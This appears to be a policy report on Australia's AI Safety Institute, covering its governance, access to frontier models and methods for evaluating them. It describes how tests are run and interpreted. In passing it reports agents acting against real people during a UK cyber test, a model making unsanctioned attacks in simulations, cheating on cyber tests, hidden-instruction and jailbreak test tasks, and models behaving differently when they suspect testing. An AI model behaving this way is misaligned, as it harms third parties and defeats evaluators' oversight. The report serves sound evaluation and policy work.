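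Like the Australian institute, the UK institute is part of government and has no regulatory powers, so neither feature can explain why the UK institute has more influence. Ayres told senators that Australia was following the British and Canadian models. Wilson's remark about Conroy's background would matter more if Conroy were to run the tests herself, but the department advertised a separate job for that.

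A better argument for independence is that the department exists to promote economic growth, and its ministers want AI companies to invest in Australia. On the day the institute opened, Charlton urged the country in *Speech to AFR AI Summit* to build an AI industry, not just rent one. Six weeks later he warned of AI systems that cheat and deceive, and Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young pointed out that one of these systems came from a company hoping to expand massively in Australia. If the institute found a serious fault in such a company's model, its report would go up through officials who were also trying to attract the company's investment.

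Conroy is not especially senior either. General manager is the lowest senior executive grade, below head of division, deputy secretary and departmental secretary. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2026) shows that acting officials held all three posts above hers on 2 June, the day the institute opened. That may have been a coincidence of leave and promotions. But Conroy was not listed as a witness, and Ayres defended the institute to the senators.

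The government chose this arrangement for practical reasons. Ayres wanted the institute "in the heart of government", close to the ministers and regulators who would use its advice. A statutory body would have needed an act of parliament, which would have delayed the opening. It would also have needed its own payroll, lawyers and computer support, all of which the department can provide. With a budget of A$7.5 million a year, paying for these services could easily have left it with several fewer researchers.

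At its present size, the institute is probably better off inside the department, but it lacks protection against a minister or senior official who does not want a finding published. The government could provide some by committing to publish evaluations by default, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets. It promised in the National AI Plan that the institute would operate transparently, but the record so far is poor. Ministers did not announce Conroy's appointment, which the independent senator David Pocock raised at the June hearing, and much of what the public knows about the institute's design comes from freedom of information requests.

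The institute's place in government has also become less central. In July 2026 Albanese created an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to the department's *Office of AI*, the office will coordinate agencies across government and design the new AI standards that parliament is to enact. The institute remains in the industry department, so its technical advice now has to reach a policy team in another department.

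### Frontier risks or present harms

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told ABC News that the new body must choose its focus carefully, because its funding made it hard to give meaningful support and advice. Some experts want it to concentrate on what the most advanced models may soon be able to do, while others want it to deal with discrimination, privacy breaches, scams and unexplained automated decisions.

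Charlton wants to address both of what he called the "two horizons" of AI safety. The near one covers everyday matters such as whether chatbots are safe for children and whether employers use AI to monitor workers harmfully. The far one covers AI that helps people make biological weapons, systems that act with little human oversight, and models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. He did not want either to crowd out the other, though he devoted most of the speech to the far one. According to Weatherall, Conroy said at the same event that she planned to cover both, with attention to harms that affect the most marginalised people.

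One clear reason for the institute to fund frontier work is that existing regulators are not equipped to do it. Australia has regulators for medicines, consumer goods and online safety, but none of them is responsible for finding out whether a new model can plan a cyber-attack. The department's advertisement for a head of research and testing reflects this gap by listing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyber capabilities, loss of control, influence on public opinion, and wider risks to society.

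Those who put present harms first can reply that the UK institute already studies frontier risks with 17 times the funding, and that another small team repeating its tests would add little. Deepfakes and scams are already harming Australians. Regulators may understand the relevant law and still be unable to tell whether a company's technical explanation is true. A few specialists to help them might do more good than yet another evaluation of the same model.

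The agreement with Britain pulls the institute towards work on frontier AI, since the UK institute does not work on bias and can offer little help with discrimination by automated systems. The two institutes' concerns do overlap on fraud and child sexual abuse.

The institute can reasonably cover both horizons if it studies models and passes what it learns to regulators, who then deal with individual cases. It could not manage two full research programmes. The February design is closer to the first approach, since two of the four teams mainly work with other parts of government. However, this leaves fewer people to produce the technical knowledge that those teams are meant to share.

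### Testing alone or with partners

Charlton told the forum that Australia was building "a national testing capability", but the only testing he described was with partners. He also said that agreements with Britain and Canada gave the institute access to shared methods, expertise and intelligence. This claim goes further than the official accounts of the British agreement.

Relying on partners saves money and time. The UK institute gives away much of its testing software, and the Signals Directorate has cyber specialists whom the institute would struggle to hire. But partners have their own priorities, and an institute that depends on another agency's researchers can lose them through decisions in which it has no say. At the June hearing, CSIRO's acting chief executive, Elanor Huntington, confirmed that the agency was cutting an estimated 300 to 350 research roles. CSIRO was also due to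 receive an extra A$387.4 million over four years, and Huntington was confident that it could deliver its planned research. The testimony does not show whether AI safety staff were among those leaving.

The Australian Academy of Science has argued for more national capability, citing Australia's loss of access to the most advanced American models in June 2026. The episode is a good reason to worry about dependence on other countries, but a larger testing team would not have solved that problem, because Australian evaluators cannot test a model they are not allowed to use. More domestic staff would instead help the institute check the test results it receives. A British result depends on how the testers prompted the model, how many attempts they allowed and what tools they gave it. Someone in Canberra has to understand those choices before advising a minister.

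A sensible minimum would be a team that can repeat a partner's test, notice when it has gone wrong, and design a few tests for conditions specific to Australia. This is much less than the UK institute does, and it may be achievable on A$8.8 million a year if the institute spends a large part of the money on technical staff and computing.

### Signs of strain

The clearest warning sign would be if, by June 2027, a year after its opening, the institute had not published an evaluation that its own staff ran on a frontier model. That would probably mean that it is too small or that policy work is taking up too much of its time. Secrecy could justify withholding results, but the institute could still say how many models it had tested and broadly how, as its British counterpart does.

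The institute had A$3.5 million for 2025–26, a financial year that ended four weeks after it opened. Some of that would have gone on preparations, but if its accounts show a large underspend for that year, and especially for the next, that would suggest it could not find the people it wanted. Separate headcounts for technical and policy staff would be more informative than a total, as would the number of projects that depend on one specialist, since those projects could end if that person left.

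If the institute were spread too thin, it might issue short papers on many subjects and never return to any of them, or join every exercise of the Network while outside researchers did the Australian share of the work. It might test models only after developers had replaced them. Regulators would get slow or generic answers to technical questions. The institute's team for handling those requests should have figures on how many arrive and how long each answer takes.

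The department planned from the start to set performance indicators and design a framework for evaluating the institute. It does not appear to have published either.

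## Getting access to the models

The Australian institute can use the UK institute's tests, but it also needs access to models to run them on. A few American companies own the most capable models, and what an evaluator can learn depends on which version a company provides and when.

### Five kinds of access

| Access | What a tester can find out | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Public product, such as a chatbot | How the model treats ordinary users, and whether it refuses dangerous requests | Safeguards hide part of what the model can do, and the company can change the product at any time |
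| Developer interface, through which software sends requests to the model | How the model performs over thousands of automated trials, or as an AI agent using the tester's own tools | Many safeguards still apply, and the company may be able to see the requests |
| Version with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards | The company has to agree, and the results do not show how well the safeguards hold |
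| Pre-deployment access | Whether the model is dangerous, while the company can still fix it or delay the release | Time is often short, and the released version may differ |
| Downloadable weights, the numbers a model learns in training | How the model works inside, and how easily someone could strip out its safeguards or retrain it | The tester needs powerful computers, and the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private |

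Pre-deployment access concerns timing, so it can come with safeguards or without them.

The results of a safety test can depend on which version of a model the tester uses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic released Fable to the public with safeguards, and gave Mythos, with some of them lifted, to a smaller group. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI* explains that Fable's safeguards divert potentially dangerous questions to less capable models. A tester who ran a hacking test on Fable might therefore measure a weaker model and conclude that there was little to worry about. A tester with only Mythos would learn what the model can do, but not whether an ordinary customer could get it to do the same, so judging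 the risk properly requires access to both.

The Australian institute can pay for access to public AI products and developer interfaces like any other customer. That is enough to study, for example, how chatbots respond to children. It has to negotiate for access to versions without safeguards or models not yet on sale.

### How the UK institute gets access

The UK's AI Security Institute negotiates with each developer and has no legal power to demand access to a model. Companies cooperate partly because the testing is useful to them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Government scientists can also judge some dangers, such as a model helping with weapons, better than most companies can. The institute also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Mint reported that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, attributed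 its access to "trusted relationships".

This arrangement is vulnerable to pressure from a developer's own government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also point to growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. Developers can increasingly get an outside opinion on a new model without relying on the UK.

### Australia's memorandums with developers

Tim Ayres and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a memorandum on 1 April 2026, shortly before the company announced Mythos Preview. The Australian Government (2026) published the memorandum in full. Its one clause on the Australian institute provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" to build a shared understanding of new capabilities and risks. Anthropic will also explore safety research with Australian universities. Most of the rest concerns economic data, energy, data centres, start-ups and skills. The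 memorandum has no legal effect and does not mention early access, joint evaluations or a duty to share findings.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described the deal more generously, saying it would share its findings on new capabilities and risks and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". It said the deal mirrored its arrangements with institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, where "early access" had helped governments form their own view of the technology. This comes close to promising Australia early access, but does not promise it. Australian officials could fairly cite the announcement to the company, but Anthropic could abandon a press statement even more easily than a non-binding memorandum.

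The parties to the memorandum may have meant to settle the details later. In a brief for the ministers, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) compared the memorandum to a "head agreement", under which departments and Anthropic might negotiate specific work on AI safety. In March a senior official, Simon Writer, had circulated a draft confidentiality deed with the draft memorandum. A company would normally want such a deed before handing over an unreleased model. Neither a signed deed nor a detailed safety agreement appears to be public.

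The brief also lists what the government wanted from the meeting with Amodei. Investment comes first, and access to models is not on the list.

Microsoft signed a similar memorandum on 23 April. The version the Australian Government (2026) published is more specific about safety. It includes exchanges on evaluating high-risk capabilities, and work with the Australian institute on people who rely too heavily on chatbots or become emotionally dependent on them. This fits the near "horizon" that Charlton wants the institute to cover. Like the Anthropic memorandum, it has no legal effect and gives the institute no right to test anything.

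The federal government does not appear to have a memorandum with OpenAI or Google. OpenAI signed one with South Australia in August, which mostly covers training, research and the use of AI in state services. The techAU article *South Australia just inked a historic AI deal with OpenAI* describes it as the company's first with an Australian state or territory. The apparent lack of a federal agreement with OpenAI is awkward because OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare statistics portal in June.

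### The June shutdown

The Australian Signals Directorate negotiated access to Mythos to look for weaknesses in software, according to The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*. The access lasted about two weeks. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. National Law Review called it the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

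Anthropic responded by turning both models off for everyone, including Americans. QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* explains that it did so because providers of online AI services know roughly where their users are, but not their nationality. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

The government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable's use for hacking. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, backed the order on national security grounds, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic later worked with the government and with Amazon, whose researchers had found the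 method. Anthropic concluded that the method exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos-level models, but strengthened Fable's safeguards anyway.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the start of July, less than three weeks after imposing them, and Australian users regained access to Fable on 2 July. Only a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos, which left the Australian agencies without it. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to its other partners. Information Age reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reserved the right to require a licence again. There seems to be no later public statement that the Australian agencies got Mythos back.

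The US government was also delaying other companies' models by then. In late June, OpenAI postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

### The dispute over British testing

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that the UK institute had not received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

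According to The Indian Express, the institute confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. If that was accurate, Australia's security agencies did not have the model either. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had not explained the restriction to the institute.

The institute still had access to some models. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported on 9 September that, according to the Cabinet Office, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the previous week.

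On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. On the record, the British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

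Two details of the September reports are unclear. The US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, either American testers finished with GPT-6 Astra before the British began, or the White House made an exception, and the public record does not show which. Kelly (2026) also wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, but Mythos 5.1 is the only withheld model named in the reports.

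Around the end of September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI met at the White House and voluntarily accepted independent evaluation, among other commitments. The Lowy Institute's *Australia's AI edge is staying ready, not leading the race* notes that the accord is not legislation and that nobody has yet tested how well it works. It is unclear whether a foreign government's institute would count as an independent evaluator.

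On 12 October Kanishka Narayan announced that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph, which had broken the news the day before, credited Narayan's lobbying. Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III, according to a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit.

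Bloomberg called this the reversal of a US policy. Narayan's word "retain" is more cautious and fits the government's position, since ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Google was not one of the companies in the reported White House request, and Narayan did not list every model under test, so it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. When reporters asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

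No further restriction on the institute had come to light by early December. According to 10 Downing Street, Andy Burnham asked AI companies at the end of November to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend. British access still depended on requests and personal contacts.

### What the dispute means for Australia

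Britain regained its access within 17 days of the Politico report, but it had the world's best-funded institute of its kind, a cabinet minister for AI and the king's help. Australia could not count on doing the same. It should expect periods when the UK institute has no findings to share on an important model, and it may not learn of these gaps from public statements. The two institutes could agree that the UK institute will tell its Australian counterpart, in confidence, whenever it cannot test a major model. Otherwise Australian ministers might assume that a model is safe because they have received no warning about it.

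The October announcement concerned British testers, and nothing in the public accounts extends it to Britain's partners. Renewed access for the Signals Directorate would not necessarily help the Australian institute either. Anthropic might want one set of terms for an agency that uses Mythos as a customer to find holes in its own networks, and another for an institute that evaluates the model and reports on its dangers.

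### Bargaining for access

The simplest step would be to complete the agreement with Anthropic and seek similar ones with OpenAI and Google. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* recommends memorandums with American developers that set out the terms of access, and suggests tying the growth of data centres in Australia to that access. The April memorandum does not make this link, though in it Anthropic agreed to follow the government's expectations for data centres. According to the department's brief, the prospect of cost-effective renewable energy attracts Anthropic to Australia, so the government has something to offer. But trading investment for access would also give the government a reason not to upset the developers that invest.

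A useful agreement would specify which version of a model the institute receives, how long before release, and what it may publish. It would not have helped Australia on 12 June, because the US government's order would have prevented Anthropic from honouring it. But such orders have been rare so far, and for most of 2026 the more basic problem was that Australia had no published right to early access.

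Australia could also bargain alongside other middle powers. Leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme within a week of the June order, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Australia is not in the G7 but belongs to the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Burnham wants the G20 to agree that independent experts can check how developers manage risks.

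The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI* argues that Australia's immediate priority should be to influence how the United States shares models with its allies. The Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* notes that no authority enforces rules between states, which means little would hold Washington to a deal on sharing models. Donald Trump has also dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported. A narrow request, such as common terms for testing by allied institutes, seems more likely to succeed than a global treaty.

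The allies' interests also differ. Britain has just regained its own access and may not want to risk it by arguing for Australia's. But a shared arrangement would make it harder for Washington to cut off one country quietly, and Britain has learned that it can be cut off too.

### A legal duty on developers

Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Australia, and the government has proposed requiring companies to allow independent evaluation. Under either rule, the institute would no longer need a company's goodwill to examine a model on the Australian market.

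The duty would be weakest for the most dangerous models. Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 to anyone outside the United States, so a rule about products on sale in Australia would not have covered the model. A company under an American export order could not obey both governments and would probably withdraw from the smaller market. Australians would then lose the product, and the institute still could not test it. If Britain, Canada and Australia passed similar laws, leaving all three markets would cost a developer more, but the conflict with American law would remain.

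### The case for national capability

Sam Berkovic, president of the Australian Academy of Science, draws a broader lesson from the events of June, arguing that Australia "cannot escape needing to invest in sovereign capability". Berkovic suggests specialised Australian models for fighting bushfires, improving health and protecting the Great Barrier Reef. The Academy wants more spending on research, high-performance computing and skilled workers, and argues that private data centres alone will not make up the shortfall. It points out that Australia's investment in research and development has been falling for over a decade and is below the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

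The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* goes further, calling for a model that Australia owns and runs and a rule that companies building data centres reserve part of their computing capacity for the country. The United States Studies Centre replies that a frontier model would be too expensive and that Australia has few natural advantages in building one. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Strategist article accepts that an Australian model would be behind the frontier.

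A harder disagreement is whether negotiated access can ever be enough. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* dismisses agency that depends on bargaining as "managed dependency", almost the same phrase that the United States Studies Centre uses for its preferred strategy. The Strategist article argues that Australia should choose the areas where it cannot tolerate an outside veto and be independent there. This is a sensible way to plan public services, because a hospital that lost access to its American model could fall back on a less capable Australian one.

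Owning an Australian model would not replace access to American models, because testing it would show the institute very little about what Mythos can do. Of the things the Academy argues for, computers and trained people would help the institute most. They would be useful whichever company's model it needed to test, and especially for models whose weights anyone can download.

### Testing open-weight models

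The Australian institute could study an open-weight model without the developer's permission. It could run the model on its own isolated computers, remove the safeguards, examine the internal workings and publish what it found. Once the institute had a copy, neither the developer nor a foreign government could switch the model off.

However, open models are behind the best closed ones. In cyber tests by the AI Security Institute, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. These estimates cover only cyber tasks, and the gap could be quite different for biology or persuasion.

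The UK institute found in May that the length of hacking task a frontier model can complete doubles every few months. If it doubles every four months, an open model 4 to 7 months behind could handle tasks only 30 to 50 per cent as long as those the newest closed models can complete. Tests on open models would then understate what the closed models can do.

Open models are still worth testing for their own sake. Criminals can download them as easily as the institute can, and a developer cannot recall a dangerous one after publishing it. The gap between closed and open models also gives defenders a rough deadline. If the UK institute finds that a closed model can break into a certain kind of network, Australia may have 4 to 7 months to protect such networks before a freely available model can do something similar. A three-month delay in sharing the finding with Canberra would use up much of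 that time.

This makes open models a good place for the Australian institute to start. It would have to pay for computing, but the work would train its staff and produce results to exchange with the UK institute. These results would also strengthen Australia's case for access to closed models, since developers have more reason to share an unreleased model with testers who have already found something useful. The department could negotiate the missing safety agreement with Anthropic in the meantime.

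## Testing models and comparing results

To test a model, an institute has to turn a general worry about AI into a number that other people can check. Another institute can make little use of that number unless it knows how the testers produced it.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Australian ministers might want to know whether a new model could help a lone criminal break into a small company's computer systems. The Network's guide, *Best Practice* (2026), sets out a sequence of steps that suits this question, although it mainly covers tests simpler than those of AI agents.

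Testers first have to narrow the question. Whether a model can "help a criminal" is too broad to measure, so they might test whether it can find and exploit common software flaws without human help. They should also record what they leave out, such as deceiving staff with fake emails.

Next, the testers choose tasks. Cyber testers often use "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a small practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Public collections of tasks are free and let testers compare their scores with other people's, but a developer may have trained the model on the answers. Private tasks reduce that risk but cost more to produce. The tasks should vary in difficulty, because testers can't compare models using a test that every model passes or every model fails. If human experts have tried the same tasks, testers can also compare the model's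 score with theirs.

A language model only produces text, so testers need extra software, called scaffolding, to carry out the commands it writes and return the results. They run this software inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer system. They choose the agent's tools and limit the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They also decide whether to leave the developer's safeguards on and whether to let the model reach the internet. In July 2026 the UK institute ran a routine cyber test with open internet access, and some agents acted against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

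Testers then adjust prompts and settings to bring out what the model can do, a process called elicitation. If they did this on the tasks used for the final score, they would fit their set-up to those tasks and could overstate the model's ability. The Network suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for a first look, 70 to 80 per cent of the total for tuning, and a separate 20 to 30 per cent for the final run. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they make the results of small tests less precise. With 100 tasks, only about 25 would count towards the result, and a score of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way.

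A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers run each task several times. How they combine the results depends on the risk they are assessing. The average success rate shows how reliable the model is. The share of tasks it solves at least once in ten attempts is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and it can be much higher. A model with a 30 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt would solve it at least once in ten attempts about 97 per cent of the time.

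Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to grade because the model either finds the hidden text or does not. Open-ended answers need human graders or another AI model that marks the answers against written criteria. Testers who use a model to grade answers should compare a sample of its marks with human ones.

Before trusting the score, testers read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. They may find that a missing file made a task impossible, or that the model looked up the answer online instead of attempting the hack. They should keep the transcripts with the exact model version, code and settings, because a partner would need them to repeat the test. The published result should include the number of tasks and attempts and a margin of error.

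### What sharing the software saves

Much of the work of testing a model is the same for every test. Inspect, a free toolkit from the UK institute that dates from spring 2024, can do this part by running the tasks, scoring the answers and keeping the logs. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests. In June 2026 the institute added a guide to the surrounding infrastructure, including how to isolate risky tests, control spending on models and run the largest open models.

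The UK institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* gives an example of how Inspect can save work. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, replaced its own system with Inspect after a three-month trial, citing features that "would take us months to build ourselves". The Australian institute could likewise avoid spending its first year writing test software. It would still need people who can write good tasks, and access to any tests the UK institute keeps private.

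Using the same software also makes results easier to compare, but any fault in it would affect both institutes' results. If Inspect mishandled a certain kind of command, both institutes might understate a model's ability by a similar amount and take the matching results as confirmation. Occasionally repeating tests on different software, such as Singapore's Moonshot toolkit, would help catch such errors.

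### An invented example: 42 successes against 55

Suppose a British and an Australian team each run 100 hacking tasks on the same model. The Australians record 42 successes and the British 55.

If each team drew its own tasks from the same large pool, the results are independent samples. The standard error of the gap is √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100), or about 7 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 13-point gap, from about −1 to +27 points. Because the interval includes zero, chance could plausibly explain the whole gap. With 400 tasks each and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 20 points, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap.

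Running four times as many tasks is expensive. It is usually better for both teams to run the same 100 tasks and compare the results one by one:

| | British team succeeded | British team failed |
|---|---|---|
| Australian team succeeded | 38 | 4 |
| Australian team failed | 17 | 41 |

The teams got the same result on 79 tasks, so the gap comes from the other 21. The standard error is now √(21 − 13² ÷ 100) ÷ 100, or about 4.4 points, which gives an interval of roughly 4 to 22 points. Because both teams ran the same tasks, chance differences in task difficulty no longer add to the uncertainty. How much pairing helps depends on how often the teams agree on individual tasks.

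Running each of the 100 tasks ten times would give each team 1,000 results, but this would help less than it might seem, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

With paired results, the teams also know which transcripts to read. Suppose they examine the 17 tasks that only the British solved and find that the Australian runs hit a lower token limit in 8, lacked a required sandbox tool in 4, and had a correct answer rejected by the grader because of its format in 2. The other 3 have no obvious cause. If fixing these problems turned all 14 explained failures into successes, the Australian score would rise to 56 and the gap would disappear. To confirm this, both teams would have to rerun all 100 tasks with common settings, because rerunning only the failures could raise a score but not lower it.

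### The Network's joint tests

Australia was comparing test results with other countries before it had an institute. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each member's role in the three joint testing exercises that the Network had published by October 2026.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; UK for a cyber strand | Singapore for leaks and fraud; UK for cyber |
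| Other participants | Not named in the report | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, US | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Two unnamed models for leaks and fraud; two unnamed open models for cyber |
| Tasks | Three benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts | 156 leak and fraud tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |
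| Australia's part | Not documented | Ran its own Mandarin tests; contributed to cyber analysis | Ran cyber tests; checked marking; translated; proposed measures; analysed transcripts |

In the pilot, the American team found that Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The Australian AI Safety Institute says Australia has contributed to joint work on testing foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. If that refers to the pilot, there is no public record of what the Australians did.

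*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether two models' safeguards hold outside English. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Across the languages, human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's responses and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. The exception was privacy, where the models did about 8 and 14 points worse in English than in the best other language.

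Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia ran its own tests in Mandarin, and Japan in Japanese, to see whether a slightly different computing environment changed the results. Britain and Australia would need to do the same kind of check before relying on an important finding. The main results came from a single run per language, but Vij and colleagues recommend several runs. They also recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. For example, Canadian reviewers noticed that a copyright test involving T. S. Eliot did not work in Canada, where the copyright in his poems had expired.

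The July 2025 exercise tested agents for leaks and fraud, using simulated tools so that their actions affected no one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that some tasks were openly malicious, while others hid a malicious instruction in material the agent had to read. Others were harmless but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a list of messages that included a password. The larger model passed about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent. These rates were well below those in the language exercise, although the models and tasks were different.

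The pass rates reflect both safety and ability, because an agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless task. Lack of ability could also make an agent look safer. Canadian reviewers found that agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, probably because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The reviewers expected safety in Farsi to decline as the models improved. French reviewers recommended separate pass rates for malicious tasks, harmless tasks and tasks containing hidden malicious instructions, because a single figure is very hard to interpret.

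Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU ran the hacking tests. They used 40 professional-level tasks from a collection called Cybench and 79 from another called InterCode, with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. They then changed one setting at a time and found that the choice of collection mattered most. In one set of runs, the two models succeeded in about 57 and 68 per cent of attempts on InterCode, but only 8 and 11 per cent on Cybench. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and going from five attempts to ten barely reduced the uncertainty.

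The report on the exercise also appears to contain an error. According to its detailed analysis, raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E's performance and had little effect on Model F's. The summary of findings reverses the two models, so a partner who read only the summary would tune the wrong one.

Adan and colleagues report that Australia, Singapore and the UK were the only members to run models in both the language and agent exercises, though Australia led neither. This experience is useful for a new institute, but the researchers who have it may not work there.

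Singapore and South Korea have since run a follow-up together, testing whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). They chose the subject because agents in the Network's exercise had mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. No comparable British–Australian test appears to be public.

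### The UK cyber findings

For the cyber research that the British government cited in May, the UK institute used a narrow set of tasks to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model can complete 80 per cent of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the horizon would grow to nearly three times its length at the slower rate and nearly six times at the faster rate.

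Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The AI Security Institute said it was unclear whether this was the start of a faster trend, which is fair given results from two models.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* adds evidence from simulated attacks. Researchers tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each time they multiplied the computing budget, performance rose by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulations from start to finish.

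The 4.7-month estimate was based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens. That was enough for the open models in the Network's 2025 exercise, but it may be too low for newer ones. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported that raising such limits changes a model's measured ability and how fast the field appears to advance. The figures behind the May announcement may therefore understate what an attacker with plenty of money could do.

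A model that cheats will score too high if the grader counts its shortcut as a success. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

The AI Security Institute has since published results on newer models, though apparently not a new doubling time. In its July comparison of open and closed models, it found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on narrow tasks. On the longer simulations, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The estimated lag therefore ranges from 4 to 7 months, depending on the kind of test.

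In the same month, the UK institute and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models. The two institutes had also tested models together in 2024. In September the UK institute reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. That result is about how the model behaves, so it does not update the estimates of hacking ability. The May figures predate several newer models, so an Australian official who wants a current picture would need results for the specific model in question.

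### Where scores mislead

A poor test set-up usually makes a model look less capable than it is. In the Network's cyber tests, a keyword search found signs of a faulty computing environment in 40 per cent of one model's failures and 13 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the actual file was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail.

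Tools and budgets also affect each other. When researchers removed the agents' tool for running Python programs, the agents usually worked around its absence, but on InterCode, token use rose about 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. A token limit that was ample with the tool might have been too low without it.

A test is saturated when the leading models all score near the top, because it can no longer show which is more capable. Two models might score 97 and 98 per cent even though one is far more capable, which might wrongly suggest that progress has stopped. The UK institute's simulations could also become saturated, now that models have begun to complete one of them. Its testers will need harder tasks, perhaps including networks with active defenders.

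Test results can mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. One agent in the Network's exercise agreed to create a fake identity and use it to apply for an American social security number, then advised using such simulations responsibly, so it may have thought the task was pretend. If it complied only for that reason, the test overstated the danger. A test would understate the danger if a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

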